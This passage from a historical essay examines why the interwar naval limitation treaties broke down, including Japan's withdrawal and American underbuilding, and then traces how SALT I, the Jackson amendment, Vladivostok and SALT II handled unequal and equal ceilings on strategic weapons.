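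- After any other change of circumstances a party could alter its announced program for the year, again after consultation, but not the size of its ships. Building by another signatory within the limits did not count as such a change.

These clauses made the treaty depend heavily on Japan, which had not signed it. By early 1937 Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had agreed to the 14-inch gun limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, according to a telegram at the U.S. Department of State. Japan refused on March 27, and the limit went back to 16 inches. Britain had already designed its new battleships around the 14-inch gun and kept it, according to the Navy General Board.

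Naval attachés in Tokyo suspected that Japan was planning battleships of as much as 50,000 tons, according to the U.S. Department of State. On February 5, 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to assure them that it would keep to the treaty's limits. A Japanese naval official told the press that giving this assurance would be a step back toward "the yoke of the ratio system," according to Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*. Japan formally refused a week later, Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1938). The three governments then used the escalator clause, and in June they raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons. The treaty was meant to run until the end of 1942, but its main limit had lasted little more than two years.

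### How the fleets compared with their quotas

For most of the period the United States did not have the navy that the treaties allowed it. U.S. Naval Institute (1966) gives the figures for the end of 1933:

| American warships | Tons | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the treaties | 1,186,000 | 100% |
| In existence | 1,038,660 | 88% |
| In existence and not over age | 708,550 | 60% |

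The treaties classed a ship as over age once it was old enough to replace, at about 20 years for a large ship and 13 for a submarine. Of the U.S. Navy's 372 ships, 288 were over age, including nearly all the destroyers and submarines. Its modern ships amounted to 60 percent of the tonnage the treaties allowed the United States, the same share to which the Americans had fought hard to limit Japan. Japan's quotas under the two treaties totaled about 763,000 tons. If Japan had filled them with modern ships, it would have had 8 percent more modern tonnage than the United States, despite the large American lead the treaties were supposed to guarantee.

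Congress was the main reason. It had passed only five acts authorizing warships since 1919 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938). One bill to replace old destroyers and submarines and add carriers passed the Senate by 44 to 21 but died in the House (U.S. Senate). The Depression changed the politics, as governments that had limited their navies to save money started to see warships as a way to put people back to work. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt spent $238 million from a job-creation fund on 32 naval vessels.

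The Vinson-Trammell Act followed in March 1934. Its first section set the size of the navy "at the limit prescribed by those treaties" (U.S. Congress, *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy*, 1934). The act authorized 99,200 tons of destroyers, 35,530 tons of submarines and a carrier of about 15,000 tons. It also let the president replace other ships as they became over age without a new authorization for each batch, though Congress still had to vote the money. Columbia University's *The New Deal Yard, 1933* counts 65 destroyers, 30 submarines and 1,184 aircraft, and says the ships were due for completion by 1942.

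In *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, Roosevelt (1934) said that the act did not order a single additional ship and that Congress had approved building "up to and not beyond" treaty strength. This was accurate, but the act turned a maximum into a target. Before it passed, the United States was already building six times as much tonnage as Japan, according to Time's *Army & Navy*. A country that had neglected its quota could rearm quickly without breaking any rule, while a rival that had kept closer to its own could build little more in response without exceeding it.

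Once the limits lapsed, Japan built the two largest battleships ever completed, the Yamato and the Musashi. Each displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old treaty limit, and carried 18.1-inch guns. Japan could not match the number of ships the United States could build, so it tried to build more powerful ones and kept their size secret to delay a response. The same program included two large aircraft carriers, the Shokaku and the Zuikaku, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

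### Whether the ratio held back America more than Japan

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who accepted 60 percent in 1922, thought the treaty was worth more to Japan than another ten percentage points because it stopped the Americans from building. The National Interest reports that he told colleagues "avoidance of war with America through diplomatic means" was the essence of national defense. Later accounts attribute to Yamamoto the blunter view that the ratio was a limit on the United States. If he held that view, he kept it out of his work in London, where he represented a government that wanted to abolish the ratio. The National Interest also quotes him as hoping that Britain and the United States would one day be "kowtowing" to Japan.

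American legislation after the treaties expired allows a rough test. A naval act of May 1938 raised the authorized fleet by about a fifth, and another in June 1940 raised it further. The 1940 totals come from the text of the act at the U.S. Congress, and subtracting the increases it lists gives the earlier ones:

| | Quota in the 1930 treaty | Authorized from 1938 | Authorized from June 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
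| Cruisers | 323,500 tons | 412,524 tons | 479,024 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 81,956 tons | 102,956 tons |

In July 1940 Congress authorized another 1,325,000 tons of warships, more than the entire fleet the treaties had allowed. By December 1941 American yards were building almost four surface warships for every one being built in Japan. Kato had been right that the United States could outbuild Japan if nothing limited construction.

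Keeping the ratio might not have prevented all of the American buildup. The July 1940 act came a few weeks after France fell to Germany, and the 1922 treaty let a party at war suspend most of its obligations. Congress was also responding to Japan's actions in China and its refusal to disclose its battleships. Between 1922 and 1934, the treaty mainly stopped the Americans from building battleships. Congress kept the navy well below any limit the treaties would have set on other types of ship. The ratio protected Japan at the beginning, when 15 large American ships were under construction, and could have protected it again from about 1938, when it would have been most useful. Japan had given up the ratio two years earlier, along with the ban on new American bases in the western Pacific.

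### Resentment of an inferior rank

Japanese officials usually explained their withdrawal as a matter of equality. The best evidence that they meant equal rank rather than equal fleets comes from the foreign minister, Hirota Koki. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* reports that in September 1934 he told an American diplomat that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to the British or American one. Japan was asking for the right to ships it said it did not plan to build, so it presumably valued the right itself. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that by 1936, years of bargaining over numbers had turned navies into measures of status as well as safety.

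But Japan had accepted a lower ratio since 1922, and even Kato Kanji was willing to settle for 70 percent in 1930. Equality also had practical value, since a low common limit would have removed most of the American lead. The navy was partly responsible for the public resentment. Grew wrote that Japan's leaders had deliberately built up public demand for parity. He noted that newspapers insisted Japan needed at least parity to defend itself while boasting that its navy was already stronger than America's. Public feeling probably made it hard for the government to compromise in 1935, but it does not explain why the navy wanted to leave the treaty system.

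### The collapse of the settlement in China

The Washington naval treaty was part of a larger bargain that included promises about China. After 1931 the United States had a new reason to want strength in the western Pacific. Davis cited the situation in the Far East when he refused to change the ratios, and Ambassador Grew thought that without the ratio his government would have to choose between bluffing and withdrawing from Asia.

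This explains American firmness better than it explains Japanese withdrawal. The officers who wanted to leave had been organizing since the 1920s, before the invasion of Manchuria, and Japan did not give notice until more than three years after it. A U.S. State Department telegram distinguished between Japan's legal right to leave the naval treaty and its illegal violation of the Nine-Power Treaty.

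Japan's conquest of Manchuria made a new bargain very hard to find. In 1922 Japan could trade tonnage for security in its own waters. By 1935 no number of ships would have satisfied both Japan, which intended to keep Manchuria, and the United States, which refused to recognize the conquest. Scholars have argued ever since over whether arms can be limited separately from political disputes. *Sunken Treaties* (Emily Goldman, 1993) describes some who held that reasonable people with technical knowledge could do this, and others who held that negotiators must settle the political dispute at the same time. The 1922 conference addressed both arms and politics, but the 1934 talks hardly touched the politics.

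### Politics inside Japan

*Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) argues that the Japanese navy had a duty to oppose arms control that endangered the country, and that by the mid-1930s it had sound military reasons to think the treaties did. Fatton therefore focuses on why the government agreed to withdraw. He attributes its decision to defects in civil-military relations, dating back to the late nineteenth century, that gave the navy far more political influence than it should have had.

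The order of events supports this explanation. In 1930 a gunman shot the prime minister who had overruled the General Staff with the emperor's help. In May 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, although his party had attacked the London Treaty. Grew reported in 1934 that plots against the government were constantly hatching. Takahashi Korekiyo, again finance minister, kept opposing large increases for the armed services, and rebellious soldiers killed him in his bed in February 1936. By then the treaty's supporters had also lost their positions in the navy. The civilians had a strong argument on cost, since the army and navy were already taking about 47 percent of the 1935–36 budget, but few people could still safely make it.

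Japanese politics only partly explains why the treaties broke down. Hirota, a civilian, also wanted the 1922 treaty to expire, and the other governments did not try very hard to save it. Roosevelt sent an admiral and a diplomat to the London conference in 1935, whereas Herbert Hoover had sent two cabinet members in 1930. The British prime minister did not attend, and Britain had made separate naval agreements in Europe, including one with Germany in 1935. Both the United States and Britain expected to win a naval arms race.

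### Aircraft and expiry dates

New technology gave Japan a reason to dislike the treaties, but it probably does not explain why Japan left them. A fleet with carriers could strike much farther than the battle line that the negotiators of 1922 had in mind, and officials in Washington believed that the Japanese feared carriers more than any other warship, the New Zealand Herald's *Ratio System* (1934) reported. The treaties did not limit the number of aircraft. But they had limited carriers at 5:5:3 from the start, so the powers could have argued about carriers within the system. Both navies still measured themselves mainly in battleships, and Japan was unlikely to have built the battleship Yamato if it had left because it thought battleships were obsolete.

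The treaties' expiry dates made it easier for Japan to leave. The London quotas would end in 1936, and any party could end the Washington treaty at the same time by giving notice by the end of 1934. Kato's faction could therefore get Japan out of both treaties without persuading the government to break its word. The timing also made renewal harder, because the conference met just as Japan's share of heavy cruisers was about to start falling under the 1930 compromise.

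A later end date would not necessarily have saved the treaties, since the Washington treaty would have continued if nobody had given notice. Davis blamed rigidity and hoped that the more flexible treaty of 1936 would last longer. That treaty had an escalator clause for almost every contingency, but it collapsed sooner than either of the earlier ones.

### American underbuilding

Grew believed that Japan had based its naval policy on the premise that the United States would never build up to its quota. Two Republican presidents, a strong peace movement and the Depression all supported that premise. If Japanese officers accepted it, they underestimated the danger of a race, because they compared their fleet with the one America had rather than the one it could build. Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer cites political scientists, including Robert Kaufman, who conclude from the Washington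 conference that an arms agreement should not assume that public opinion restrains both sides equally. American voters and legislators kept their navy below its limit, while almost nobody in Japan could do the same.

The opposite reading also has some support. The Vinson-Trammell Act became law in March 1934, and Japan announced its demand for equality that autumn. From Tokyo's perspective, the Americans had left their treaty quotas unfilled and were now starting to fill them. If both countries had filled their quotas, Japan's modern tonnage would have fallen from 108 percent of the American total to 64 percent without any change in the treaty. But Kato Kanji had wanted 70 percent or nothing long before 1934, so the act can have affected only the timing and size of the demand.

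Grew predicted that Japan would never invite a naval race and would compromise once the American ships were finished. But Japan invited one in 1936, when the American building program still had several years to run. His advice may have been sound but too late. Had the United States kept its fleet at full strength from 1922, Japanese planners would have known more clearly what they were giving up, though it is hard to say whether that would have strengthened Hamaguchi or Kato Kanji.

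Of the six explanations, domestic politics seems to account for the most, because it explains both who wanted to leave and why nobody stopped them. The expiry dates explain the timing of the breakdown, and Manchuria explains why the other side would not make concessions to prevent it. Stephen Pelz, in *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), treats the failure of the conference as the start of the race that ended in the Pacific war.

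### What the treaties achieved while they lasted

The powers scrapped the ships they had promised to, and for more than a decade the three largest navies built almost no battleships. Legislatures cut naval budgets. Takahashi told the Japanese parliament that the Washington conference would leave "a little surplus for the future." According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians generally agree that the system saved money and improved relations between the powers but never ended the navies' professional rivalry.

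People who had lived through the Second World War judged the naval treaties differently depending on where they lived. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the standard history of the U.S. Navy in the war, thought the treaties had left Guam and the Philippines defenseless and that the navy would have been better prepared without them. Many Japanese writers concluded that Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war by keeping them.

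Goldstein and Maurer argue that the treaties kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. The argument is fair for battleships, which the treaties barred both countries from replacing until the end of 1936. It is weaker for destroyers and submarines, because the United States could have built a modern fleet of them at any time and chose not to. The limits may also have improved American naval thinking. With no bases beyond Hawaii and no new battleships, naval officers worked on carriers, long-range submarines and ways to supply a fleet at sea, which were all central to how the United States fought Japan after 1941.

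## How SALT I froze unequal numbers and provoked a demand for equal ones

On May 26, 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set the same limits for both countries on weapons that shoot down missiles. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles left the Soviet Union with nearly 40 percent more launchers than the United States. Congress approved it, but asked the president to seek equal numbers in any future treaty.

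### What the freeze allowed

The two governments meant the Interim Agreement to last five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. Soviet negotiators agreed not to start building more land-based launchers but would not declare how many they had, so the text gave no number for them. American intelligence put the Soviet figure at 1,618, including launchers still under construction. The United States had 1,054 and was building no more. The protocol gave numbers for submarines. The table uses the figures in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), which reprints the text with a commentary.

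| | United States | Soviet Union | United States as a share of the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers at signing | 1,054 | 1,618 | 65% |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 | 89% |
| Total launchers at signing | 1,710 | 2,358 | 73% |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 | 75% |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 | 71% |

To exceed its starting number at sea, a country had to dismantle one older launcher for each new one. If the Soviet Union took all 210 replacements from its land-based force, it would have 950 launchers at sea and 1,408 on land, for the same total of 2,358. The rule held the totals steady while encouraging both countries to move missiles into submarines, where an enemy could not easily destroy them. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, points out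 that the old Soviet land-based missiles were large and poorly protected, which made them most useful for striking first.

The limits on quality were much looser. Both countries could put new missiles in existing silos, but they could not convert launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. The Soviet delegation would not agree on what "heavy" meant, so the Americans announced that they would count any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light one in service as heavy. The two delegations agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. A silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more volume (1.15³), so this rule left room for a much bigger missile.

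The agreement did not limit bombers, mobile land-based launchers or the number of warheads on a missile.

### Why the Soviet numbers were higher

A freeze favors whichever country has been building. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers in 1967 and was fitting its missiles with MIRVs instead. The Soviet Union kept building while the diplomats talked. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history, its land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the negotiations, and its submarine launchers quadrupled. As in 1921, the ratio depended on when one measured it:

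| Land-based missiles | United States | Soviet Union | United States as a share of the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When talks began in 1969 | 1,054 | about 1,000 | about 105% |
| At signing in 1972, counting those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 | 65% |
| In 1977, if the Soviet Union kept adding 200 a year | 1,054 | about 2,500 | about 42% |

The Nixon administration defended the agreement by citing the Soviet buildup it expected without one. Kissinger's office estimated that Soviet shipyards, which were building eight or nine missile submarines a year, could expand the fleet to 80 or 85 in five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978 because its next submarine was not ready.

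William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, objected to this comparison. In Senate testimony that the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) reprinted, he said that it deliberately ignored the levels at the start of the talks. Comparing the agreement with those levels shows how much the United States had lost while it negotiated. The administration's comparison is useful for judging whether to sign, but only if the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept building, and Kissinger's office conceded that it might not have.

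Geography explained some of the gap at sea. Soviet submarines had farther to travel to their patrol areas, and Kissinger told members of Congress that the Soviet Union needed three submarines for every two American ones to keep the same number on station. By that estimate, 62 Soviet submarines could keep as many on station as about 41 American ones, the number the United States had.

### What the United States had in return

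The administration argued that American advantages outside the agreement made up for the Soviet lead in launchers. The most important was in warheads. In the Senate debate printed in the Congressional Record (1972), Hubert Humphrey put the American total at 5,700, and Kissinger claimed a two-to-one lead. MIRVs were widening that lead, and Kissinger's office expected the new Minuteman III missile to raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100. The agreement counted a submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles as 16 launchers, although it could carry 160 warheads, ten on each missile.

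The United States also had more than twice as many heavy bombers. It was equipping about 280 of them to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each, so that a crew could attack without flying directly over the target. The lead changed hands from one measure to the next:

| Measure in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 | Soviet Union |
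| Heavy bombers | about 450 | about 190 | United States |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 | Soviet Union |
| Warheads | 5,700 | about half as many | United States |
| Total explosive power in megatons | less | more | Soviet Union |
| Equivalent megatonnage | more | less | United States |

The last two lines measure the same warheads in different ways. Equivalent megatonnage accounts for how a large warhead wastes much of its energy on ground it has already destroyed. Analysts calculate it by raising the yield of each warhead, in megatons, to the power of two-thirds and adding the results. One 8-megaton warhead scores 4, while eight 1-megaton warheads with the same total yield score 8. A country with many small warheads can therefore lead by this measure while trailing in total megatons.

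Kissinger said that once bombers were included, each side had roughly the same number of launchers. This was generous, since the Soviet Union still had 388 more than the United States (2,548 to 2,160).

He also cited America's forward-based systems, the nuclear-armed aircraft at bases and on carriers within reach of the Soviet Union. Britain and France also had missile submarines, and the Soviet government claimed in a unilateral statement the right to add to its submarines if America's NATO allies added to theirs. The United States rejected the claim.

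### Why equality was easier for missile defenses

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It also put the same limits on both countries' large radars. Unlike the Interim Agreement, it had no end date, according to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry. In 1974 the two governments reduced this to one area each.

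Equal limits on missile defenses required both sides to give up little, because neither had built much. The Soviet Union had a small system around Moscow. The United States had started work at two of its 12 planned sites, and Kissinger's office believed that Congress would not pay for the full program under any circumstances. But an equal ceiling on offensive launchers would have required the Soviet Union to scrap hundreds or the United States to build hundreds more.

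Interceptors were also easier to compare than bombers and submarines, and the limits were low enough that small differences mattered little. If 200 Soviet interceptors had each stopped one warhead, they would have stopped less than 4 percent of the American total.

The defenses were less equal in practical value than in number. Kissinger's office noted that the Moscow system also gave some protection against China, Britain and France, while critics were likely to call a Washington defense useless. But the treaty made the imbalance in offensive weapons less dangerous. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie told the Senate in August 1972 that both countries had now accepted that they would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Neither needed to match the other's missiles one for one as long as enough of its own could survive an attack and reach their targets.

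### The Jackson amendment

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, thought future agreements should follow the example of the ABM Treaty rather than the Interim Agreement. His amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement cited the equality in the ABM Treaty and urged the president to seek a treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" those allowed the Soviet Union. It also called for vigorous research and modernization.

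Jackson argued that the American advantages were temporary and the Soviet ones would be permanent. The Soviet Union could develop MIRVs, but a treaty would stop the United States from building more launchers. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, according to a newspaper column in the Congressional Record. If both countries put three warheads on every land-based missile, the United States would have 3,162 warheads on those missiles and the Soviet Union 4,854. The Soviet advantage could be larger because many Soviet missiles had more throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry.

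Jackson's supporters also worried about how the numbers would look. Senator James Allen said that the agreement froze the United States into nuclear inferiority. In the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973), Van Cleave told Jackson's subcommittee that Soviet leaders saw the balance of strategic forces as an expression of political power, whereas American negotiators had asked only whether the United States could still retaliate. If he was right, a visible Soviet lead might make Moscow bolder in a crisis even if the lead had no military use.

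Senator Frank Church replied that neither country could gain any advantage from surplus warheads once each could destroy the other in retaliation. Humphrey said that two of the 41 American missile submarines could destroy more than 100 of the largest Soviet cities. Even if a Soviet attack destroyed every American silo, the submarines at sea would survive.

This was a strong argument about deterring an attack on American cities, but a weaker answer to Van Cleave, because governments may draw political conclusions from numbers that make no military difference. It also gave the United States little reason to prefer unequal numbers, since if extra weapons were useless, the Soviet Union would lose nothing by giving up its lead. Church's better argument was that Moscow would refuse to negotiate on Jackson's terms. Muskie feared that both countries would instead build up to equality in every type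 of weapon, which would defeat the purpose of the talks.

Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed replacing Jackson's text with a call for "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency," taking into account both the number and quality of weapons. Jackson answered that these words were vague and that the United States could not verify quality, such as how many warheads a Soviet missile carried. The Senate rejected Fulbright's version by 48 votes to 38 on September 14, 1972. It adopted Jackson's the same day by 56 to 35, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress*, and the House accepted the amended resolution by 308 to 4.

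### What the amendment required of later negotiators

The amendment only urged and requested, so it did not legally bind the president. A 1979 film, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT*, overstated its force by saying that it required the next treaty to be equal. But the amendment was hard to ignore politically, because 56 senators had backed Jackson. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block one even if all 100 vote.

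The amendment did not specify what to count. Michael Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) collects Jackson's explanations, which changed during the debate. On August 3, Jackson asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On August 11, he wanted equal launchers, with an allowance for throw-weight. By September 7, he was including bombers. Adding them reduced the Soviet lead from 648, counting only missile launchers, to 388.

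Other supporters read the amendment differently. Senator John Stennis, a cosponsor, thought it covered warheads and destructive power. The White House endorsed the amendment but not Jackson's view that it excluded American nuclear forces in Europe from the count. Krepon argues that Jackson wanted wording that almost nobody could oppose, so that he could later judge whether a treaty met it.

The amendment was also one-sided, since it opposed lower limits only for the United States. An equal ceiling was the obvious way to satisfy it with a treaty Moscow might also sign, and the two governments agreed on equal totals in 1974. But equal numbers of launchers would not by themselves protect American silos from Soviet MIRVs. Jackson's allowance for throw-weight addressed that danger more directly, but he had left it out of the amendment.

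### Essential equivalence, and equality and equal security

American officials in the 1970s came to call their goal essential equivalence. They accepted that the two forces would differ, and that one side's lead in one measure could offset the other's lead in another, as long as the forces were equal overall. This was closer to Fulbright's overall equality than to Jackson's equal launchers, but it allowed for an equal ceiling on the total. In practice, the Americans applied it mainly to intercontinental weapons.

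The Soviet formula was "equality and equal security," which later appeared in the preamble of the second SALT treaty, as the National Academies record. Under this formula, a fair agreement also had to allow for geography, allies and the nuclear forces of third countries. The United States had made a similar argument against Japan's demand for equal fleets in 1936.

The dispute over forward-based aircraft showed how much the two ideas differed. Soviet negotiators wanted to count any American weapon that could hit Soviet territory, including fighter-bombers in Europe. They did not want to count their own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. The Americans replied that the aircraft were there to defend allies and that the talks should cover only intercontinental weapons.

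As a hypothetical example of what was at stake, suppose each superpower has 2,000 intercontinental weapons. The United States also has 500 aircraft that can reach the Soviet Union, its allies have 100 missiles, and the Soviet Union has 600 medium-range missiles aimed at those allies.

| What counts | American side | Soviet side |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental weapons of the two superpowers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
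| Every superpower weapon that can hit the other superpower | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| The same, plus the missiles of America's allies | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| The same, plus Soviet missiles aimed at those allies | 2,600 | 2,600 |

The two sides are equal under the American rule (first line), but the West leads by 600 under the Soviet rule (third line). They are equal again in the last line only because the count includes attacks on allies, which would have made Western Europe's security part of a negotiation between two countries.

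Senators disagreed about how much the aircraft mattered. Symington, a former secretary of the air force, said American fighters could reach Moscow with at most one refueling, and one plane could carry about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. He also cited 14 large aircraft carriers. Jackson said perhaps a few tens of the planes in Europe could survive a Soviet attack and reach the Soviet Union. The planes flew from about 40 exposed bases, their main job was conventional war, and the United States might lose the bases, as it had already lost those in France and Libya.

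Jackson had good reasons not to trade away the planes in a treaty that the allies had no part in negotiating. His argument that the planes should be left out because they were vulnerable was less convincing. Symington pointed out that American silos were vulnerable too, and nobody proposed to leave them out. A plane that might not survive a Soviet attack could still be used in an American one, so Soviet planners had reason to count it. But Symington's proposal to strike the word "intercontinental" from the amendment would have let the Soviet Union raise the issue of the planes without requiring it to count its own medium-range missiles.

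The Interim Agreement had avoided this dispute by leaving out both countries' bombers and the forward-based aircraft while allowing the Soviet Union more missile launchers. Jackson's demand for equal intercontinental forces would take away the extra launchers, which had served as compensation, but leave the forward-based aircraft in place. Soviet negotiators then had to either accept equal totals that ignored those aircraft or insist on counting them, which the United States had already refused to do.

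## How equal ceilings worked from Vladivostok to New START

In November 1974, Leonid Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford met outside Vladivostok and agreed that each country could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, meaning launchers for long-range missiles plus heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of those could be missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union accepted these equal totals even though they left out the American aircraft based near its borders. Washington and Moscow used equal ceilings in every major strategic weapons treaty from then through New START, but changed what they counted.

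### The Vladivostok formula

Ford went to the meeting with a plan that would have delayed equality. It allowed the United States 2,200 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union 2,400 until the end of 1983, and both could have 2,400 by 1985. According to a record of the talks at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Brezhnev asked about keeping the Soviet Union ahead in launchers and the United States ahead in MIRVs for the whole agreement. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, said he would personally prefer that on strategic grounds, because under an equal limit the last 200 American weapons "would not be very good systems." Ford agreed on the substance but thought he could not win support for an unequal agreement at home, where the Jackson amendment had made equality the test for an agreement.

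Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, answered that Soviet leaders would face questions too, about American bases in Europe and the British and French nuclear forces. Later that evening Brezhnev proposed limits of 2,400 and 1,320 for both countries for the whole period, which he said he and Ford could easily explain to their people. The joint statement that the White House (1974) released the next day mentioned only "a certain agreed aggregate number." Ford announced the figures on December 2, once he had them in writing.

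The second figure, 1,320, limited missiles rather than warheads. Kissinger told Brezhnev that the United States would count any missile it detected with MIRVs as one missile, whether it carried three warheads or 23. Brezhnev replied that nobody could count the warheads anyway. A force of 1,320 missiles would carry 3,960 warheads at three each, the load of an American Minuteman III, and 13,200 at ten each. If the limit had applied to warheads, the 600 Minuteman IIIs in the American plan would have exceeded it by themselves, with 1,800.

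The ceilings were easy to accept because they required little change from either side. In *SALT Fact Sheet*, written for the National Security Council, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974) put the Soviet force at about 2,500 delivery vehicles and the American force at 2,300. Under the ceiling of 2,400, the Soviet Union would have to give up about 100, and the United States could add 100. The Americans planned to have 1,450 missiles with MIRVs by 1983, so the limit of 1,320 meant giving up 130 missiles they had not yet built. The Soviet Union had barely started to deploy MIRVs and could build up to the limit. Aviation Week (1974) commented that the agreement let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated."

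Ford defended the agreement at a news conference, printed by the Department of State (1974), by arguing that both forces would otherwise have grown well past these levels. As with the 1972 freeze, the agreement's value depended on a forecast of Soviet building that nobody could check. The high ceiling also gave the United States a reason to keep weapons it might have retired. Ford told reporters that he had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling," and Kissinger explained to Brezhnev that the Americans could reach 2,400 only by keeping some old B-52 bombers and Polaris submarines.

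Lower ceilings were much harder to negotiate. In March 1977 the new Carter administration proposed significant reductions and tighter limits on weapon quality. The Soviet government rejected the plan as inconsistent with Vladivostok, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Negotiators needed two more years to turn the Vladivostok numbers into a treaty.

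### Who had to cut what under SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the second SALT treaty in Vienna on June 18, 1979. It set four ceilings, each covering a subset of the weapons counted under the one before, and both governments declared how many weapons they had in each category. The table adds up these declarations, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces.

| What counted | Ceiling for each side | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
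|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The Soviet Union would have had to remove 104 weapons within six months of the treaty's entry into force and another 150 by the end of 1981, together about 10 percent of its force. The United States would have had to remove 33, which it could have done fairly easily because the treaty counted weapons in storage, including many mothballed B-52s.

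Neither country had to remove any missiles with MIRVs. Under the limit of 1,200 such missiles, the United States could add 154 and the Soviet Union 448. A country that reached that limit could use the remaining 120 places under the 1,320 ceiling only for bombers with cruise missiles, which are pilotless weapons that fly like small aircraft. The United States had three such bombers in 1979 and planned many more.

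The treaty never entered into force, so the Soviet Union had no legal duty to make its 254 cuts. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. Each government said it would observe the limits as long as the other did. They kept to this arrangement, with growing American complaints about Soviet violations, until President Ronald Reagan abandoned it in May 1986.

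### The counting rules

Each side checked the other mainly with satellites and by intercepting radio signals from missile tests. Neither method could show what was on a missile in its silo, so the treaty counted missiles by type. After one test with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had also flown with single warheads, but every missile of these three types counted as having MIRVs.

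The Soviet delegation resisted this rule for years. In November 1975 it was still rejecting the American wording on instructions from Moscow, according to notes in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. By 1979 Moscow had accepted the rule and even agreed to count every launcher in two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where some missiles had no MIRVs. The rule could overstate a country's force but was unlikely to understate it, which made it useful to a government worried about cheating.

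The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each missile. An existing type of land-based missile could carry no more than its owner had put on that type in a test by May 1, 1979. Any submarine missile could carry up to 14, the most that either country had tested on one. The text at The American Presidency Project gives the test figures:

| Missile | Owner | Based | Most warheads tested | Most warheads allowed |
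|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | land | 7 | 3, under a separate promise |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | sea | 14 | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | sea | 7 | 14 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | land | 4 | 4 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | land | 6 | 6 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | land | 10 | 10 |
| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union | sea | 7 | 14 |

These caps applied to each missile, and the treaty did not limit the total number of warheads. Each country could also introduce one new type of light land-based missile with up to ten warheads.

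Some of the rules closed gaps in the 1972 agreement, which had let a silo's volume grow by half. The new limit was 32 percent, the increase from making a silo 15 percent wider but no deeper (1.15² ≈ 1.32). The negotiators also finally agreed to define a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight than the SS-19, the largest existing light missile.

Bombers were harder because the same airframe could do several jobs. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and promised to give them visible features showing that they could not carry out a bombing mission. The treaty also exempted Soviet anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber.

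The rule for counting bombers with cruise missiles changed after Vladivostok. The aide-mémoire of December 1974, kept by the U.S. State Department, counted each air-launched missile with a range above 600 kilometers as one delivery vehicle. The Soviet government took this to mean every kind of missile, while the Americans said it meant only ballistic ones, which hardly existed. The Americans largely won in SALT II, which counted a bomber with cruise missiles as one vehicle and limited bombers of existing types to 20 such missiles each. A force of 120 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each would have filled the entire ceiling of 2,400 under the Soviet reading, but only 120 places under SALT II.

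### Heavy missiles and throw-weight

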